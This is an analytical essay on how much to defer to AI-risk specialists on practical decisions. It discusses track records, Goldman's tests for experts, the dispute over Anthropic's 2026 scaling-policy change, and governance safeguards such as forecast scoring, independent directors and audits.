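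Famous cases can mislead even when observers count both successes and failures. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 decisions, with equally good results on average. In the cautious group, 1% of decisions end in triumph and 1% in disaster. In the bold group, each figure is 5%. The bold group will produce five-sixths of both the triumphs and the disasters. People who act on unusual beliefs may be like the bold group. If so, their early warnings about COVID-19 and their part in the OpenAI crisis are better evidence of their willingness to act than of the quality of their judgment.

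Hindsight distorts the cases too. It now seems obvious that OpenAI's staff would revolt, though few people outside the company would have predicted it a week earlier. Hindsight can also make foresight look better than it was. Participants in the 2019 brainstorm suggested many threats, and readers hear about administrative trouble because that one came true. A long enough list of dangers will usually include the right one. Many participants named administrative trouble, but they were writing in a shared document and may have copied one another. To assess their foresight fairly, we would also need to know how seriously they took the other threats.

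The cases also overlap. Open Philanthropy was the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder. LessWrong, the forum where rationalists discussed Falkovich's essay, grew out of a blog that people at the institute helped start. Several staff at the institute had hoped for money from Bankman-Fried. A fault in a shared culture could appear in several of these organizations, so the five cases may provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

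Even an unbiased sample would have to be large. Suppose catastrophe specialists make good practical decisions 60% of the time and comparable outsiders 70% of the time. That difference would matter a lot to a board, but a standard statistical test would need about 350 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Judges would also have to agree on which decisions were good, ideally without knowing the outcomes.

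Cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims. The Future of Humanity Institute's history shows that people can foresee a danger to their own organization and still fail to deal with it, and the early COVID-19 warnings show that people who think about extinction can be useful in an ordinary emergency. Cases can also suggest where to look for mistakes. At OpenAI and at the institute, people identified a problem and then mishandled the colleagues whose cooperation they needed. A forecasting test would not reveal that kind of mistake.

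Open Philanthropy's record comes closest to the evidence needed for a fair comparison, because staff recorded hundreds of ordinary predictions before they knew the outcomes. An organization could do the same with its own decisions by writing down each quarter how likely its main donor is to pay, how likely a new manager is to stay, and what it plans to do if either forecast is wrong. Someone else could then score the results.

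## How far to trust AI-risk specialists on practical matters

An AI-risk specialist is someone whose main work is to study or reduce large-scale dangers from AI. A minister might ask one whether a new AI model will help someone make a weapon, when AI will be able to do most office work, how likely AI is to kill everyone, and whether to announce a new law before or after an election. The specialist may answer all four questions with equal confidence, but the minister has much better reasons to trust some of the answers than others.

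### Four kinds of question

| Question | Record that exists | What would justify deference |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems behave? | Many experiments, which other researchers can often repeat | Correct predictions about new models, made before anyone tests them |
| How fast will AI progress? | A few years of scored forecasts | More accurate dated forecasts than other people's, in both fast and slow periods |
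| How likely is a catastrophe? | No outcomes to score | No record can justify it yet, so the case has to rest on arguments and on forecasts of earlier steps |
| How should one run an organization, choose partners or time a political move? | Scattered cases and very few scored forecasts | Good results on similar decisions, with reasons written down beforehand and somebody else judging the results |

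Specialists most deserve deference on how AI systems behave, because they can run a test and see the result within days. But inferring real-world danger from test results still takes judgment. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) reports that more than nine months and a randomized trial later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Other tests are getting harder to interpret as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, but acknowledged that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

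AI experts have predicted the speed of AI progress better than superforecasters have, although their record is short and both groups expected less progress than happened. Specialists can explain how AI might cause a catastrophe, but nobody can show that the probabilities they give are accurate.

Practical questions are unusual because specialists could keep a good record of their judgments but rarely do. A specialist who has hired thirty people or advised on ten bills has produced plenty of results, but probably never wrote down what they expected. Cowen used a practical failure to cast doubt on forecasts of catastrophe. The minister could make the opposite mistake by letting respect for the adviser's work on catastrophe settle a question about elections.

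### How much credit carries over

If people's scores on two skills follow a normal distribution, we should expect someone's score on the second to be their score on the first multiplied by the correlation between the two, with both scores measured in standard deviations above or below average. The table applies this formula to a specialist who is two standard deviations above average at forecasting catastrophes, which is about the 98th percentile.

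| Correlation between the skills | Expected practical risk judgment | Percentile | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 standard deviations above average | 66th | 34% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 standard deviations above average | 88th | 7% |

If the correlation between the two skills is 0.2, an outstanding forecaster of catastrophes is likely to be slightly better than average at judging practical risks, with about a one in three chance of being worse than average. If the correlation is 0.6, the same person is probably a good choice for a board.

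Nobody knows the true correlation between skill at reasoning about catastrophes and practical risk judgment. The two figures are close to correlations in Mellers, Baker and colleagues' surveys, but the choice of participants inflated the higher one. The true correlation could also be below 0.2, particularly among people who have all spent their careers on the same subject.

Direct evidence of practical risk judgment is much more useful than evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, unless the two skills are highly correlated. Suppose the board knows that another candidate is one standard deviation above average at practical risk judgment. At a correlation of 0.2, the specialist would have to be five standard deviations above average at forecasting catastrophes to be an equally good choice, and fewer than one person in three million is. At a correlation of 0.6, the specialist would have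 to be 1.7 standard deviations above average, as about one person in twenty is. Real boards know less than this about either candidate, and nobody can measure who is two standard deviations above average at forecasting extinction.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

The best-known dispute about a specialist's record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has put the chance that AI with the wrong goals kills everyone at close to 100%. People new to the subject often adopt the views of somebody they respect, which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thinks is reasonable until they have studied the arguments. But in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), he warned against giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight. He considered Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology "at best fairly mixed" and thought Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views too confidently.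 Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and that his own team would be able to build artificial general intelligence before 2010.

The prediction about his team is more relevant here because it was partly about what an organization could achieve, the kind of judgment funders and directors make all the time. However, it was at least twelve years old when Garfinkel wrote, and people can learn from early mistakes. A list of failures also can't show how good someone's record is without a list of successes chosen by the same criteria.

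Several people replied that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. They agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that an original thinker can be valuable even if nobody should copy their probabilities. One suggestion was to correct for his overconfidence and then give the corrected view a lot of weight.

A hypothetical example shows why this might be right. Suppose a thinker is 90% sure of each of their unusual claims, and 45% of them are true. Their Brier score is about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. But if only 5% of unusual claims in the field are true, a funder looking for neglected research should read this thinker first.

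An original but overconfident adviser is useful to a funder who makes many small grants, because a few successes can make up for a lot of failures. Such an adviser is much less useful to a minister who can announce a law only once, or a charity that has to accept or refuse its largest donor, because they need to know whether the chance of success is 45% or 90%.

Garfinkel later wrote that he should either have dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. The argument over Yudkowsky's record continued in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its safety policy and Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. In the comments under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had made the prediction, so that they could read it in context. Keeping a dated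 list of predictions can make a person's record much easier for others to trust.

### Goldman's tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposes five things a novice can look at when choosing between two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give and how well they answer each other, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

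Agreement among experts counts for little if the others are simply following one of them. Track records are useful because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, someone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted date without knowing how to calculate that date.

Critics argue that a novice needs some expertise to apply the tests properly. To judge whether an expert answered an objection well, for example, the novice has to know whether the objection was a good one. A novice who feels able to decide this may be trespassing in the way Ballantyne warned experts about. The criticism is weakest for track records, but those are unavailable for extinction and rare for practical decisions. A minister choosing between two AI-risk specialists will therefore often have to rely on the tests that are hardest to apply.

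### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic became the subject of such a disagreement in 2026. Its critics included many people who share its leaders' concern about AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), chief executive Dario Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders had signed an earlier statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, about the risk of extinction. In November 2026 the center organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

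Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing if a model reached a new level before the protections were ready. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote contained an escape clause. By the second version, the clause let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

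On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that drops the general commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

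Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clearly leads every competitor. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company also promised to publish a list of safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

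Holden Karnofsky, who used to help lead Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite of the company's policy. He argues that the old policy had useful effects, since it pushed many teams to make the models harder to trick into helping with weapons. But the next level seemed to require protecting models from state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something close to it. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached the next level. Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone, without convincing evidence of danger, would probably look like a false alarm.

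Some critics felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he suspected there was some truth in this but had seen surprisingly few specific examples. He also accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

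*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November on the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, went further. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, and the share offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

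Anthropic's own prospectus supports part of the first accusation. It warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares is unsure whether expecting to build a dangerous technology more safely than others justifies building it. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

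Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development is possible and so raises the industry's standard. He thinks this works far better for a company at the frontier. He pointed to choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support, such as strict biological safeguards and its support for California's AI safety law. He agreed that the company could have handled three of the nine items better, including a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

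The two sides are partly using different standards. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index ranked Anthropic first of nine companies but gave it only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute's chair and its chief executive both signed the November statement. Signing it is consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because the safest company in an industry can still be unsafe.

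The disagreement about pausing is mostly about politics and competition. Suppose, for illustration, that both sides put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if nobody pauses. If Anthropic paused and others slowed down, the chance would fall to 6%. If nobody followed, less careful companies would take the lead and the chance would rise to 11%. Pausing then reduces the risk if the chance that others follow is above 20%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% would disagree about the pause even if they agreed about everything else. Years of studying how AI systems behave don't help either of them much in predicting how rival companies and governments would react.

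Goldman's tests don't settle the matter either. Both sides have published serious arguments. The signatories include winners of Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals, but a medal in mathematics isn't evidence of good judgment about corporate strategy. They range from AI-safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they probably didn't just copy each other, but they may have signed for different reasons. Anthropic's leaders have an enormous financial interest in the company, and some signatories run or helped found other AI companies. There is also hardly any track record, because predictions about the effects of a pause by one leading company remain untested.

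Outsiders can judge with more confidence how Anthropic communicated its promise. It let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and then had to deal with their anger. Like the OpenAI directors who didn't anticipate a staff revolt, it seems to have paid too little attention to how others would react. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but warmed to it, partly because they think openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation.

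### Arrangements that rely less on personal judgment

An organization can protect itself from its specialists' mistakes without first deciding how wise they are. It can score their forecasts, appoint outside directors, limit its dependence on any one funder and pay for independent audits. The evidence for these arrangements varies a good deal, and little of it comes from organizations that work on AI risk.

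Scoring people's forecasts gives them feedback on their practical judgment. Open Philanthropy learned this way that its staff were poor at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but there is no published evidence that its grants improved as a result.

Even a small organization could learn something about its director's calibration within a year by scoring the director's forecasts. Suppose the director makes twenty largely independent forecasts at 80% confidence. If the director is well calibrated, there is only about a 3% chance that twelve or fewer will come true. If such forecasts come true only 60% of the time, the chance is about 58%. A year of scoring would therefore reveal overconfidence this serious a little more than half the time.

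Anthropic's list of safety goals has a similar purpose, and in April 2026 the company reported that it had achieved two of them. But the company sets the goals and judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. Outsiders would learn more if it also published its estimated probability of meeting each goal by a given date and let someone else score the results.

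Independent directors seem to help most when they know the relevant subject. The economists Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared American companies that had corrected their published earnings with similar companies that had not. Having more independent directors made no clear difference, but companies with an independent director who had financial expertise were less likely to need a correction. Better-run companies may attract such directors, so this doesn't prove that the directors prevented errors. Still, it suggests that a charity worried about fraud should look for someone who has worked with company accounts rather than another respected thinker.

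Directors also need enough power to act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission, but as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Limiting how much a charity depends on one funder protects it even when nobody has noticed anything wrong. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of failing each year. A charity that gets 75% of its income from one donor has a 10% chance of losing all of that money. If three independent donors provide 25% each, the chance of losing all of it falls to 0.1%, though the chance of losing at least one donor rises to 27%. The protection largely disappears if all three made their money in the same industry.

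ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined the results of about 40 studies of charities and found that those with more varied income were in slightly better financial health. The average benefit may be small because looking after many donors takes time and money. A strict limit on money from any one funder could also force an AI-safety group to refuse money it can't replace, since few funders support this work. In that case, large reserves may be better protection.

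Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, so nobody can yet know how well they will work there. The best evidence comes from a very different field, pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories used to choose and pay their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund and checked for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

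If the same is true of AI, who selects and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Anthropic's policy bars people with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff from serving as outside reviewers, but Anthropic selects the reviewers. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer.

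Auditing an AI company is also harder than measuring smoke. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that one set of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. Any competent auditor could catch the delay, but finding the weak tests takes technical knowledge. Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.
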